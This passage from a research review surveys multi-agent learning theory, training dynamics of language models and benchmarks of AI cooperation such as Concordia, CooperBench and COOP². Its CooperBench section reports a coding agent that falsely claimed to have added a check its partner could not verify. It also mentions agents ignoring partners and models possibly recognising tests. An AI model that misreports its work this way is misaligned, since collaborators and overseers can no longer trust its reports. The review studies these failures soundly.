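- **Dependence on the past.** When the researchers slowly raised the discount factor during learning, the agents switched to cooperation at about 0.83. When they lowered it again, cooperation lasted until about 0.7. Between these values, an observer would need to know the agents' history to predict what they would do.

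Running an ordinary simulation often enough could reveal both outcomes, but the equations do this with much less computation and show where the boundary lies. The false convergence is less certain to occur in practice, because it requires a start very close to the boundary and no randomness. Random variation in real training would probably push the agents off the plateau sooner. Barfuss and colleagues think the same phenomena are highly likely to occur in large simulations, but they leave a systematic search to future research.

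### What the equations leave out

Averaging out the randomness makes the equations easy to analyse, but randomness can itself affect cooperation. Barfuss and colleagues cite a comparison between the equations and the random simulations they idealise, in which randomness strongly helped agents learn to cooperate, so the equations alone would underestimate cooperation in such cases. Rudd-Jones, Pérez-Ortiz and Musolesi make a related criticism of the replicator equation and similar methods. They accept these methods as a guide to general trends but consider them too simplified for analysing individual agents' decisions.

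The equations also suit only small environments. The collapsing public goods game has two states and four combinations of actions. In the textbook by Albrecht and colleagues, three apple-collecting robots have 216 combinations of actions at every step, and on a 10-by-10 grid they could stand in 970,200 arrangements, before counting the apples. Barfuss and colleagues suggest reducing such an environment to a few important states, though a researcher would have to decide which states are important. Leibo and colleagues did something similar when they reduced Gathering to a two-by-two table, but keeping several states would preserve more of the environment.

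Large populations are a separate difficulty. *Sociodynamics of Reinforcement Learning* uses evolutionary game theory to simulate many learning agents at once, but only in simple games.

Different learning algorithms also lead to different equations, and the differences can determine whether agents cooperate. For example, "lenient" learners, which forgive a teammate's early mistakes, are more likely to reach the cooperative outcome. Barfuss and colleagues write that an integrated theory is still missing. It would have to explain where the various learning rules come from, how they are related, and which of their details affect the group. So far the approach has produced a family of similar equations, rather than the "unified perspective" on game theory and AI predicted in a 2024 commentary, *Mathematics of multi-agent learning systems at the interface of game theory*.

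### Language models in training

Barfuss and colleagues mention language models only briefly, as a new way to study how people and machines interact. The learning agents they describe adjust their behaviour during play in response to rewards. A language model usually stays fixed while an agent built on it plays, so the equations are more likely to apply while the developer is still training the model.

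Reflection AI, which develops models that anyone can download, tested this. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes training in which the model writes several responses to each task and learns to produce more of the kinds that score above the group's average. If a share *π* of the responses shows some behaviour, the report uses a "replicator-type" equation for how its log-odds *L*, the logarithm of *π* ÷ (1 − *π*), change:

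rate of change of *L* ≈ 2 × *κη* × *g* × *π* × (1 − *π*)

Here *g* is how much higher responses with the behaviour score than those without it, and *κη* is a constant for the training method. Reflection AI estimated the constant from one completed training run and reused it for the others. A related equation for rewards, with the same constant, forecast the gains in 318 runs with a correlation of 0.79. A simpler forecast, based on the best score the model could reach in several attempts, had a correlation of 0.46. The equation for behaviours also predicted, from measurements before training, whether a misbehaviour would grow or shrink under different rewards. Reflection AI used such predictions to discourage habits like unnecessary formatting.

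This equation differs from the one that Barfuss and colleagues use. In the book swap, the log-odds of sending fall by 0.5 at every step, however rare sending has become. In Reflection AI's equation, a behaviour found in 1% of responses gains log-odds about 25 times more slowly than one found in half of them, because training can reinforce only behaviour that appears in the responses. Beam rarely admitted that it did not know an answer, so its developers first trained it on examples of such admissions to give later training something to reinforce. A cooperative strategy that a model almost never tries could fail to spread for the same reason, even if it would bring high rewards.

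Other researchers have described training in similar terms. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives "replicator-like dynamics" for models trained on tasks with checkable answers, and uses them to explain why a model may abandon a correct but difficult strategy for an easier one. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, and tests it on several models and training methods.

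These results are good evidence that the mathematics of selection describes how training changes a language model. They are weaker evidence about cooperation, because in Reflection AI's method a response's score depends on a grader, not on what other learning agents do. In a Stag Hunt, the advantage of hunting stag changes as the partner learns, and this feedback produces the tipping points in the collapsing environment.

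### Language models in play

After training, a model may hardly respond to the incentives that drive the learning equations. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) gave five language models a problem much like the collapsing public good. Six players start with 40 units each and can contribute 0, 2 or 4 in each of ten rounds. If the group contributes less than 120 in total, a catastrophe may destroy everything they have left. Each player's fair share of the target is 20 units. If nobody contributes, each player loses, on average, 40 units multiplied by the risk of catastrophe, so contributing is worthwhile for the group only if that risk is above 50%.

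Four of the five models contributed about 20 units at every risk level above zero. Four also contributed when there was no risk and the money was wasted. Most adjusted to what their partners contributed, but hardly any adjusted to the risk. In an earlier experiment with the same rules, groups of people reached the target in half of their games at a risk of 90% and in none at 10%. An equation in which agents gradually move towards whatever pays best would not have predicted the models' behaviour.

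Selection can still act on such models if people switch to the ones that earn more. The variable in the replicator equation is then the share of agents that run on each model. *CoopEval* (2026) and *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026) both use the equation this way. A researcher starts with a mixed population, calculates what each type of agent earns, increases the shares of those that earn more than average, and repeats. In *CoopEval*, some models did well in the original mixture but did worse later. One would expect this of a model that exploits generous partners, since its earnings fall as those partners disappear.

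Population size also matters. The replicator equation assumes an infinite population, but Huynh and colleagues used the payoffs from their games to calculate what would happen in small populations where agents copy those with higher payoffs. With six agents, all in one group, selection favoured Qwen3-235B, the model that contributed least relative to its partners. At a risk of 90%, groups chosen by this process reached the target in 47% of games, compared with 76% if the model was picked at random. With 30 agents in randomly mixed groups, selection at moderate and high risk favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which almost always contributed exactly its fair share. The favoured model changed from Qwen to Gemini with as few as seven or eight agents.

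Evolutionary theory can explain the difference. Everyone in a group faces the same catastrophe, so whoever contributes less than the others always ends up better off. In a larger population, agents also compete with members of other groups, and an agent whose group fails may earn less than one whose group succeeds. The winners could change when selection was weak or when the researchers removed one of the models.

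Developers and users can also select prompts instead of models. Huynh and colleagues cite an experiment by Luis Celiktemel and others in which prompts evolved in populations of language-model agents. The agents ended up defecting when prompts competed individually, but the prompts stayed cooperative when whole groups competed. Biologists had already shown that selection between groups can favour cooperation, and this experiment found the same effect in agents that do not learn while they play.

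## Do tests of cooperation in AI agents measure the same thing?

Researchers have published several tests of cooperation in AI agents since 2025. The tests differ in the agents' goals, whom the agents work with and what counts as success, so an agent that does well on one may do badly on another. This matters to a company that could use a test score to choose an agent to work with other agents.

### What an agent can do and what it tends to do

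An agent may fail to reach a deal because it can't find terms that suit both sides, or because it can but holds out for more. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Capabilities* separates *capabilities* (what a system can do) from *propensities* (what it tends to do). The difference affects the remedy, because more negotiation training might help an agent that lacks the skill but could make a greedy one better at getting its own way.

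The Cooperative AI Foundation's companion page, *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Propensities*, gives vengefulness, spite and attachment to a particular idea of fairness as examples of propensities. Some can help or harm depending on the situation. For example, a readiness to punish may deter cheats or prolong a feud. The Foundation also distinguishes cooperativeness from pure altruism, because an agent that always cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma is easy to exploit and few people would want to use it.

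Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026) argue that people routinely confuse both capabilities and propensities with observed performance. They see each as a stable feature of a system that shows in how its behaviour would change with the circumstances, so one game reveals little about either. To measure a capability, a researcher needs to vary the difficulty of the task while giving the agent every reason to succeed. Measuring a propensity requires a choice between options that the agent understands and could carry out equally well.

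### Finding mutual gains with strangers

Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, define cooperative intelligence as the ability to achieve goals that bring mutual gains, in many environments and with many kinds of partner. Concordia is software that simulates social scenes in text. In a contest at the NeurIPS 2024 conference, 25 teams submitted agents for five kinds of scene:

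- Friends choose a pub, though they have different favourites.
- Merchants haggle over prices.
- Workers decide whether to strike for higher wages.
- Two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders.
- Contestants on a reality show talk, then play games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma and Stag Hunt.

All five scenes are mixed-motive. If enough workers strike, everyone's wages rise, but a worker who stays at work also collects that day's pay.

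The organisers tested each agent in two ways. In "resident" scenes, most of the players were copies of the agent, with a few background players among them. This showed whether the copies could keep cooperating when some of the others did not. In "visitor" scenes, the agent joined a group of background players and had to work out how they did things. The teams could practise beforehand, but they didn't know the final scenes or partners.

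The average score was 0.426, on a scale from the lowest possible score in a scene (0) to the highest (1). Only five agents did clearly better than a baseline that the organisers called the "rational agent". Agents typically scored 10 to 20 percentage points lower in scenes that the organisers had marked in advance as requiring persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour.

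These figures don't measure how well leading models cooperate. Every agent ran on Gemma 2, a small model with 9 billion parameters that the organisers chose partly for its low cost, and the teams could write only the code around it. Several participants also reported much higher scores in the practice scenes, so they may have tailored their agents too closely to those scenes.

The score also combines capability with propensity. Smith and colleagues found that agents often lost track of their task, which is a lack of ability, and often made selfish decisions, which is a tendency. Either can lower the score. Persuasion was the main ability that set the best agents apart from the baseline, but an agent that can persuade two villages to form a useful alliance could probably also persuade them to form a bad one.

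### A definition that covers every partner

Concordia tests an agent with a limited selection of partners. Çelikok, Bandyopadhyay and Loftin (2025), in *Social Cooperation in Conversational AI Agents*, instead define mathematically what it takes for the members of a whole population to cooperate reliably with one another. The members play a repeated game in pairs, and each knows only its own preferences. They form a *socially intelligent class* if they meet two conditions with high probability:

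- **Consistency:** whatever its partner does, a member's average payoff is almost as high as if it had always played the single action that would have done best against the partner's actual moves.
- **Compatibility:** when any two members meet, each gets almost as much on average as in some Nash equilibrium of a single round. No other equilibrium may be better for both.

In the earlier example of message formats, two agents can be consistent without being compatible. If both have settled on the old format, neither could have gained by using the new one alone. But each would have done better if both had used the new one, so the agents are not compatible.

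Compatibility within a population isn't enough for an outsider to learn to cooperate with it either. Members might recognise one another by a secret handshake and punish any mistake for the rest of the game. They would do well together, but an outsider would have to copy them perfectly. The number of examples an AI would need to learn this grows exponentially with the length of the game.

Under this definition, two agents that always send their books in a repeated book swap, which is a Prisoner's Dilemma, both fail the consistency condition unless the researcher sets a very loose tolerance. They fail because each could have earned 0.5 more per round by keeping its own book. This calculation takes the partner's moves as given and ignores the chance that the partner would have retaliated. Two agents that always keep their books pass both conditions, because mutual defection is the only equilibrium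 of a single round. Concordia's reality show also includes the Prisoner's Dilemma, but its agents are supposed to find mutual gains, so the two approaches could rate the same pair of agents in opposite ways.

Çelikok and colleagues study a different kind of problem, such as an office assistant that has to learn whether a colleague prefers directness or tact. They measure the assistant's success by *altruistic regret*, which is how far the partner's payoff falls below what the partner would get in the worst of the acceptable equilibria. They prove that an assistant can keep this regret low by imitating people only until it has learned its partner's preferences, and then committing to a strategy that the partner can adapt to and still do well. They did not test this theoretical result on language models.

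### Sharing a job

Agents can also fail when they all want the same result, as in the tasks that machine learning researchers call "cooperative". *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave pairs of coding agents 652 tasks. In each task, each agent had to add a different feature to the same program. The two features were compatible but often required changes to the same code. Each agent saw only its own assignment and worked on its own copy of the program, though the two could exchange messages at any time. The researchers then merged the agents' changes, and the pair succeeded only if both features passed their tests.

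The researchers tested five models. Pairs of agents built on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded about 25% of the time, roughly half as often as a single agent building both features. In a smaller experiment with 46 tasks, the success rate fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four.

In a later version of the work, presented at a conference in October 2026, Khatua and colleagues report that pairs of human developers solved nine in ten tasks under the same constraints, while agents solved three in ten. The agents' failures are therefore probably not just a result of the tasks being hard for anyone to split. Even when each agent could build its own feature alone, the best models failed about half the time as a pair.

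Messages reduced conflicting edits but did not significantly affect success. Agents often agreed on who would edit which lines without agreeing on what the code should do. Some also ignored what they were told. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) describes an agent that warned its partner not to add a passage because doing so would create a conflict. The partner replied that it would add the complete passage, including the first agent's part, and then did so.

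Khatua and colleagues also read through 50 failures to find their causes:

| Cause | Share of failures | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Expectation | 42% | An agent acted as if its partner were not doing what it had said it was doing |
| Commitment | 32% | An agent did not do what it had promised |
| Communication | 26% | Agents left questions unanswered or did not share what they knew |

These causes are close to understanding, commitment and communication, three of the four groups of abilities that Dafoe and colleagues listed in 2020. This is some evidence that their vocabulary is useful for diagnosing real failures. However, "commitment" has a slightly different meaning here. Dafoe and colleagues were mainly concerned with how an agent can bind itself so that others can trust it, whereas in one of the coding failures, an agent falsely reported that it had added a check to the program,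 and its partner could not see the code to verify this.

By the definitions in its own glossary, CooperBench measures coordination more than cooperation. The glossary defines *collaboration* as working together towards a shared goal, and *cooperation* as collaboration in which an agent may also altruistically help another with something outside its own responsibilities. *Coordination* is the ability to act and communicate in accordance with others. A pair of agents can pass every test without altruistic help, as long as each does its own part and the parts fit together.

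### Meeting the requirements of a task

Some researchers object to judging cooperation by the final result, because a team may succeed when one member does everything, or fail despite working well together. *COOP²* (Yang, Nourzad and colleagues, 2026) defines cooperation as the process by which agents communicate, plan, revise and act to satisfy a task's constraints together. It uses four kinds of constraint. If a block needs three agents to push it, at least three must take part (participation), stand on the correct side (spatial) and push at the same time (temporal). If agents need a pickaxe to mine iron, they must make the pickaxe first (dependency).

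Yang and colleagues tested GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini and Llama-4-Scout in two simulated worlds, with teams of three or six. The agents worked separately, under a leader, or in a chain where they spoke one after another before acting. They ran each combination five times. These are the averages for six GPT-5.4 agents in a world where agents collect resources and make tools. The last two columns show how far attempts to collect resources fell short of the requirements, so lower is better:

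| How the agents worked | Score | Steps completed | Spatial shortfall | Dependency shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separately, without messages | 691.4 | 68.4 | 0.47 | 0.17 |
| Under a leader | 230.4 | 46.0 | 0.43 | 0.06 |
| In a chain | 34.6 | 21.2 | 0.25 | 0.00 |

The chain met the constraints best but had by far the lowest score. One reason is that discussion used up the agents' limited time. Another is that the measure counts shortfalls only in what agents attempted. In a chain, agents tended to follow earlier speakers and were less likely to move on to more valuable resources, which have harder requirements. A team can therefore look cooperative by this measure because it attempts little.

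Yang and colleagues suggest that a leader can help weaker models, but their results are mixed. With six agents, a leader raised GPT-5.4-mini's score from 86.8 to 141.8 and Llama's from 32.6 to 50.8. With three agents, a leader lowered both models' scores, and GPT-5.4-mini's fell from 146.8 to 39.4. Team size may matter as much as model strength, but scores varied so much between runs that five runs are too few to tell.

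Yang and colleagues' measures are more useful for repairing a plan than for ranking teams. Their program predicts which constraint a group's plans will violate and brings the relevant agents together to discuss it. In one run, agents had enough wood to make tools but still planned to gather more. After the program intervened, they made the tools and then collected stone and coal.

### Have newer models caught up?

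CooperBench's original figures are out of date. In May 2026, CooperBench (2026) published a full rerun with GPT-5.5:

| Arrangement | Success rate | Median time |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 56% | 3 min 50 s |
| Two agents with shared version control | 51% | 3 min 26 s |
| Two agents with a lead, a task list and a shared notepad | 61% | 4 min 23 s |

In the rerun, two agents no longer did only half as well as one. But the rerun also used different agent software and let the agents fetch each other's code, so we can't attribute all of the improvement to the model. When the agents had shared version control alone, in 32% of tasks they copied from each other until both had the same code, usually with only one of the two features.

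The lead fixed much of this by combining the two agents' work and testing the result. On a sample of about 50 tasks, the structured team's success rate fell from 62% to 33% without the notepad and to 42% without the task list. However, the lead typically worked for over two minutes after its teammate had finished, so the team was slower than a single agent. Its success rate was only about five percentage points higher.

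CooperBench's *CooperAgents* (2026) describes smaller experiments with GPT-5.5 on 14 pairs of closely linked features. Two agents working at the same time succeeded on two pairs, or three with an extra step to repair conflicts. A single agent succeeded on five, as did two agents working one after the other. When the first agent left a test that the second had to keep passing, they succeeded on eight. On another 14 pairs, where the second agent had not been breaking the first one's work, the extra test reduced successes from nine to eight. With so few tasks, small differences may be due to chance. In the best arrangement, the agents never worked or talked together, so it involved very little of what most people would call teamwork.

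Teams also do better than single agents in some other settings. R&D World's *Agentic coding benchmark* (2026) reports OpenAI's scores for GPT-5.6 Sol on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of practical coding. The model scored 88.8 alone and 91.9 in a mode that uses several subagents. The gain might come from good teamwork or just from more computation.

CooperBench's newest full results therefore come from a model that OpenAI has already replaced, and Concordia's come from a small 2024 model, so neither gives a current success rate for the strongest agents. The 2026 results, like those of Paliskara and colleagues, suggest that how a team is organised can matter as much as which model it uses. Tewolde's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* accordingly proposes comparing the mechanisms around agents, as *CoopEval* does, as well as the agents themselves.

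### What a human partner notices

When an agent works with a person, researchers can ask the person how it went. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues, 2026) introduces two questionnaires for this, with answers from 1 (completely disagree) to 6 (completely agree).

The Perceived Cooperativity Scale has 14 statements about a single interaction, such as whether the agent made clear what it wanted to achieve. It draws on *joint activity theory*, in which good partners share background knowledge, can predict each other and respond to each other's guidance. The Teaming Perception Scale has nine statements about whether the person and the agent felt like a team. It draws on evolutionary theory and treats cooperation as giving something up so that someone else benefits. West and colleagues also start from evolutionary theory, but they don't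 require the helper to give anything up.

In one of three studies, 94 students played the card game Hanabi, in which players see everyone's cards except their own and must rely on one another's hints. Each student played with a person, a program that followed rules based on human play, and a program that had learned by playing with the rule-based one. On average, the students rated the person 4.1 for cooperativity, the rule-based program 3.7 and the learned one 2.4.

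The students found out whether their partner was human after playing but before answering, so some of the small gap between the person and the rule-based program may reflect the students' opinions of machines. Those opinions can't easily explain the much larger gap between the two programs. The ratings also correlated strongly with how competent people thought their partner was (0.74 on average across the samples), so people may find it hard to tell a cooperative partner from a capable one.

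Attig and colleagues also had 133 electric car drivers rate Tesla's trip planner on the cooperativity scale. They left out the teaming scale because they regard the planner as a tool with no noticeable agency of its own. Even so, the answers on the cooperativity scale were about as consistent with one another as in the other studies. A high cooperativity rating therefore shows that a system seems easy to work with, but not that it pursues a goal or would give anything up for its user.

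### One agent, five results

Suppose an agent writes good code, tells its partners what it is doing and keeps its promises. In negotiations, however, it accepts any offer, however bad. It would probably get these results:

| Test | Likely result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Concordia | Low when haggling | It agrees to deals that lose it money |
| CooperBench | High | Its code works and its partner knows what to expect |
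| COOP² | High, if its messages are brief | It does its part, but long discussions use up the time limit |
| Perceived Cooperativity Scale | High | People find it open, reliable and responsive |
| Socially intelligent class | Fails | It would have earned more by refusing bad offers |

An agent that is skilled but silent might have almost the opposite results. The GPT-5.4 agents that worked separately scored highest in the resource-collecting world without sending a message, but a human partner would probably have rated such an agent poorly for communication.

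CooperBench and COOP² mainly measure capability, because the agents share a goal and have nothing to gain from failure. Even in these tests, an agent might break a promise because of poor memory or a habit of claiming success too early. Concordia measures a mixture of capability and propensity. Its contestants also designed their agents to score well, so the results are weak evidence of how the underlying model would behave without their code. The questionnaires record people's impressions of both what an agent can do and what it did. Membership in a socially intelligent class is closer to a propensity, because the agent must behave in the required way with every partner. An agent that could reach a better equilibrium but never does will fail.

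Simple games seem better suited to measuring propensity. Affonso's models could cooperate or defect with equal ease, so their cooperation rates did not depend on skill at carrying out the choice. But in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, Cecilia Tilli argues that such experiments are weak evidence of how agents will behave in the real world. Models react strongly to how a game is worded, were probably trained on text about the famous games, and may recognise that they are being tested. A model may also cooperate only because it is bad at pursuing its own interests, in which case it could stop cooperating as it becomes more capable.

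Tilli proposes measuring narrower properties one at a time, such as whether an agent keeps commitments that have begun to work against its interests, can predict what others will do, or looks for Pareto improvements. A researcher can test each property with many different tasks, including some that don't look like tests. But choosing or defining the properties wrongly could make earlier results useless, so Tilli suggests keeping simulated dilemmas as a check. For example, a researcher could measure whether two agents keep such commitments, use the results to predict whether they will maintain an alliance in a scene like Concordia's, and then run the scene to check the prediction.

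## What stands in the way of joining the literatures?

Tests of cooperation produce different results partly because their designers are trying to answer different questions. Theories are hard to join for the same reason, and also because theorists disagree about how agents choose and what counts as one agent.

### An earlier hope

Dafoe and colleagues hoped that work on artificial agents would help several other fields. In *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* (1999), Wolpert and Tumer had already expected the same of their research at NASA's Ames Research Center. They wanted to control large systems, such as constellations of satellites, with little central communication. Each satellite would learn from its own reward, and a "world utility" would measure how well the whole system did. The problem was to find rewards that would lead the satellites to a high world utility.

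Economists and biologists usually start with individuals and work out what the group will do, but Wolpert and Tumer wanted to start with the result and work back to the individuals. They hoped this would lead to insights into economics, game theory and population biology, as designing steam engines had led physicists to thermodynamics. They reported early successes in routing data through networks and in versions of the El Farol problem, where people decide whether to visit a bar that is pleasant only when it isn't crowded.

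But engineers, unlike economists, can choose everything that an agent wants. A competition regulator can only add penalties to what companies already want, as Wolpert and Tumer noted. Their approach relies on the engineer's freedom to choose, so it is hard to apply to agents with different principals. In the folding bike sale, an agent rewarded for the buyer and seller's total gain would have no reason to hold out for a better price, so no seller would want it.

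### Five aims in one field

Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2006), in *If multi-agent learning is the answer, what is the question?*, argued that researchers on multi-agent learning were pursuing several different aims, often without stating which, and that this made their results hard to compare. The journal *Artificial Intelligence* published the paper in 2007 with replies from economists and computer scientists. Shoham and colleagues identified five aims:

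| Aim | Question | Sign of success |
|---|---|---|
| Computational | What are the equilibria of this game? | A correct answer, even if the method is slow |
| Descriptive | How do people, animals or organisations learn? | A match with observed behaviour |
| "Normative" | Which learning rules are in equilibrium with one another? | Nobody gains by switching to another rule |
| Prescriptive, cooperative | How should agents with a shared reward learn? | A high reward for little communication and computation |
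| Prescriptive, non-cooperative | How should one agent learn, given the opponents it is likely to meet? | A high reward for that agent |

Wolpert and Tumer's satellites belong in the fourth row, and an agent that haggles for a seller belongs in the fifth.

One algorithm can serve several aims. In *fictitious play*, an agent counts its opponent's past moves, assumes that the opponent will keep choosing in the same proportions, and picks the best reply. It began in 1951 as a way to compute equilibria. A proof that it finds an equilibrium shows that it serves that aim, but doesn't show that people learn this way or that an agent using it would do well.

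Shoham and colleagues use this game to show that agents that learn together also teach each other:

| | Second chooses left | Second chooses right |
|---|---|---|
| **First chooses up** | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |
| **First chooses down** | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |

Down is better for the first agent whatever the second does. If the first always chooses down, the second will learn to choose left, and the first will get 2 and the second 1. But if the first keeps choosing up, the second will learn to choose right, and they will get 3 and 2 respectively. The first agent therefore does better by teaching its partner to choose right than by choosing its own best reply in each round.

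A popular standard called *no-regret* learning takes the opponent's moves as given, as does the consistency condition that Çelikok and colleagues used later. Shoham and colleagues point out that the no-regret standard therefore rules out cooperation through tit for tat in an endlessly repeated Prisoner's Dilemma.

### Replies from economists and computer scientists

In *An economist's perspective on multi-agent learning*, Fudenberg and Levine (2007) replied that economists care most about description and prediction. They mainly want to know when people's behaviour will come to resemble an equilibrium. Research with the "normative" aim doesn't help them, because it assumes the learning rules are in equilibrium from the start.

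A disagreement about rock-paper-scissors shows how much the aim of the research matters. In the game's only equilibrium, both players choose among the three moves at random with equal probability. Shoham and colleagues observed that nobody wins a championship that way. The winner of a 495-player tournament in Toronto in 2005 said that he read his opponents' minds. Fudenberg and Levine answered that the winner's behaviour is irrelevant, and that economists should ask whether the play of the whole population resembles an equilibrium.

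Suppose a third of the players always choose rock, a third always choose paper and a third always choose scissors. No individual plays at random, but someone who meets a random opponent is equally likely to face each move, so no strategy does better than any other on average. An economist who wants to predict the population can use the equilibrium, while a programmer who wants to win the tournament should look for patterns in each opponent's play.

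Fudenberg and Levine also explained that teaching a partner benefits an agent only in some settings. In a large market where agents meet at random, an agent is unlikely to meet its current partner again soon, so it might as well choose the best reply each time instead of teaching. A result about two agents that meet every day may therefore not apply to a marketplace with millions of agents.

Advice and prediction can also support each other. Fudenberg and Levine suggest that people's learning rules have evolved over a long time, so rules that work well may also describe people well. But *Multi-agent learning and the descriptive value of simple models* (Erev and Roth, 2007) reports that surprisingly simple models without foresight can predict how people learn in some settings. A learner without foresight would choose down in the game above and get 2 instead of 3, so an accurate description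 of that learner would be poor advice.

Stone (2007), in *Multiagent learning is not the answer. It is the question*, objected to describing the whole field in the language of game theory. He had worked on simulated robot football, where each player has 10 teammates and 11 opponents and makes decisions ten times a second with incomplete information. Describing this as a game is possible in principle but would not help anyone build a good team. His own agents learned particular skills, such as how and where to pass. He saw even auctions, often considered a triumph of game theory, as a partial failure, because designers had simplified the problem and bidders had found ways to exploit the results. He concluded that researchers have to consider each problem individually.

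Tuyls and Parsons (2007), in *What evolutionary game theory tells us about multiagent learning*, accepted the five aims but doubted that all research would fit into separate categories. One of their examples analyses which bidding strategies will take over in two kinds of auction if traders switch to whatever earns more. When half the traders started with a strategy that imitates people and half with an automated one, the automated strategy took over in auctions that matched buyers and sellers at set times, while the human-like one took over in auctions with continuous trading. This analysis computes equilibria, describes how traders adapt and helps a designer choose between auctions, so it doesn't fit into just one category.

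Different aims are the easiest obstacle to deal with, because researchers can state their aim in a sentence and still use one another's mathematics. Two of the respondents, Tuyls and Stone, later set out in *Multiagent Learning Paradigms* to bring several approaches into one framework by breaking them into their main components.

### One model for all the behavioural sciences

A disagreement about how agents choose is harder to resolve. Gintis, the economist whose model of strong reciprocity West and colleagues criticised, complained in *A framework for the unification of the behavioral sciences* (2007) that disciplines model the same human behaviour in incompatible ways. He wanted to make genetic and cultural evolutionary theory their common foundation, and to use a broader form of game theory to model every kind of decision.

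In Gintis's *beliefs, preferences and constraints* model, people choose what they like best among the options open to them, given what they believe. They need not be selfish. Tuyls and Parsons quote his remark that "people who are self-interested are in common parlance called sociopaths". In the book swap, the model covers both a selfish player who keeps the book and a player who sends it because they care about the other's payoff more than a third as much as their own.

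The journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published the proposal with commentaries from many fields, and some commentators preferred a different foundation. Price, Brown and Curry argued that the theory of biological adaptation is both necessary and sufficient to unify the social and natural sciences. They denied that this theory predicts that individuals maximise rationally, and pointed out that genes within one body can conflict, so a person might not be a single player with a single set of preferences.

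Others wanted Gintis to cover more. Mesoudi and Laland (2007) welcomed an evolutionary framework but asked for clearer predictions, methods besides evolutionary game theory, and more attention to how people pass on culture. In *More obstacles on the road to unification*, the anthropologist Eric Alden Smith (2007) wanted the framework to include historical accidents and how institutions limit people's decisions, and called for rigorous real-world tests.

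Researchers also disagreed about what unification means. Ainslie (2007), in *Game theory can build higher mental processes from lower ones*, named reductionism, the explanation of complex processes by simpler ones, as an obstacle. Foss (2007), in *Game theory for reformation of behavioral science based on a mistake*, thought that Gintis had misunderstood the unity of science and that the social sciences were already unified with the physical sciences.

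For a theory of AI agents, the request for clearer predictions matters most. If a language model cooperates in the last round of a game, a researcher can always say that it prefers to cooperate. This explains nothing unless the researcher can measure that preference and use it to predict other choices. Suppose an agent sends a book worth 1.5 to its partner when this lowers its own payoff by 0.5, but not when it lowers it by 1. If the agent acts out of concern for its partner, it must value the partner's payoff at between one third and two thirds of its own. The researcher can then predict its choices in other games and test those predictions.

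### What does a person like me do here?

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) start from a different account of choice in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*. They borrow three questions from the political scientists James March and Johan Olsen: what kind of situation is this, what kind of person am I, and what does a person such as I do in a situation such as this? People may never ask these questions consciously, but they act as if they had answered them.

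The model treats a person as if they had a language model in their brain. Suppose that Alice is hungry, likes apples, and sees an apple and a banana on the table. Her decision has four steps:

- What she sees calls up relevant memories.
- The language model uses them to describe the situation and the kind of person Alice is.
- It predicts what Alice will do next, just as it would predict the next words of a story.
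- Alice does what it has predicted.

The likely prediction is that Alice eats the apple. If she remembers that her friend Bob asked her to save it for him, the likely prediction becomes that she eats the banana. A memory that apples are forbidden has the same effect, but will also influence her whenever she comes across an apple in future. The model gives Alice no reward to maximise.

Leibo and colleagues also disagree that a society needs shared goals. They think societies hold together despite conflicting goals because they have ways of settling and preventing conflicts, including a common sense of what is appropriate.

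This leads them to define familiar words differently. They say that people follow a convention because of precedent, and that a behaviour is a norm if a community-wide pattern of approval or disapproval encourages it. By this definition, driving on the correct side of the road is a norm if people generally disapprove of those who drive on the wrong side. Bicchieri calls it a convention, because nobody is tempted to do otherwise.

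### Three predictions about an apple

To compare the two accounts of choice, suppose Alice's community forbids apples. An apple is worth 3 to her, a banana 2, and other people's disapproval −4. The table compares three versions of Alice. The first cares only about food and disapproval. The second also values keeping the custom at 2, a preference of the kind Gintis allows. The third does what a person like her does in such a situation.

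| Situation | Cares about food and disapproval | Also values the custom | Does what is appropriate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Others are watching | Banana | Banana | Banana |
| Alice is alone | Apple | Banana | Banana |
| Alice is alone, and the apple is worth 5 | Apple | Apple | Probably banana |

In the last row, the apple is worth 5 to the Alice who values the custom, and the banana together with the custom is worth 4. A more valuable apple matters to the Alice who follows appropriateness only if it changes how she sees the situation, for example if she is starving and now sees an emergency.

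Leibo and colleagues expect appropriateness and self-interest to differ most clearly in customs with no practical benefit. People care about what colour to wear to a funeral, and religious dissenters once accepted persecution rather than change the number of fingers with which they crossed themselves. Gintis could answer that the dissenters had a very strong preference. To test between these explanations, a researcher would need to vary how much people lose by following a custom, and separately vary how the situation is described while keeping the payoffs the same.

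Even these tests could only decide between particular versions of the two theories. In Leibo and colleagues' account, Alice can also ask herself what the rational thing to do is, and then do it. Leibo and colleagues say a theory should be judged by its usefulness, and they do not claim to describe what people are really like.

Some language models behave more like the last Alice. Most of the models that Huynh and colleagues tested contributed about their fair share to prevent a catastrophe, even when there was no risk of one. Models also respond to how the same facts are presented. The Centre for Human Progress's *Teaching AI Agents to Cooperate* (2026) cites a study in which four leading models changed a moral judgement in up to 22% of cases when the same considerations came in a different order. By contrast, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in most early rounds of Affonso's Prisoner's Dilemma but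 never in the last, as an agent that looks ahead to its payoffs would. A theory of AI agents may need both accounts, and a way to tell which one applies to a given model.

### Whose reputation is it?

Both accounts assume we know who the agent is. When a person cheats in a trade, others can remember and avoid them. But a developer can run a thousand copies of an AI agent, change its model overnight or give it a new name. If one copy cheats, traders have to decide whether to distrust that copy, every copy or the developer.

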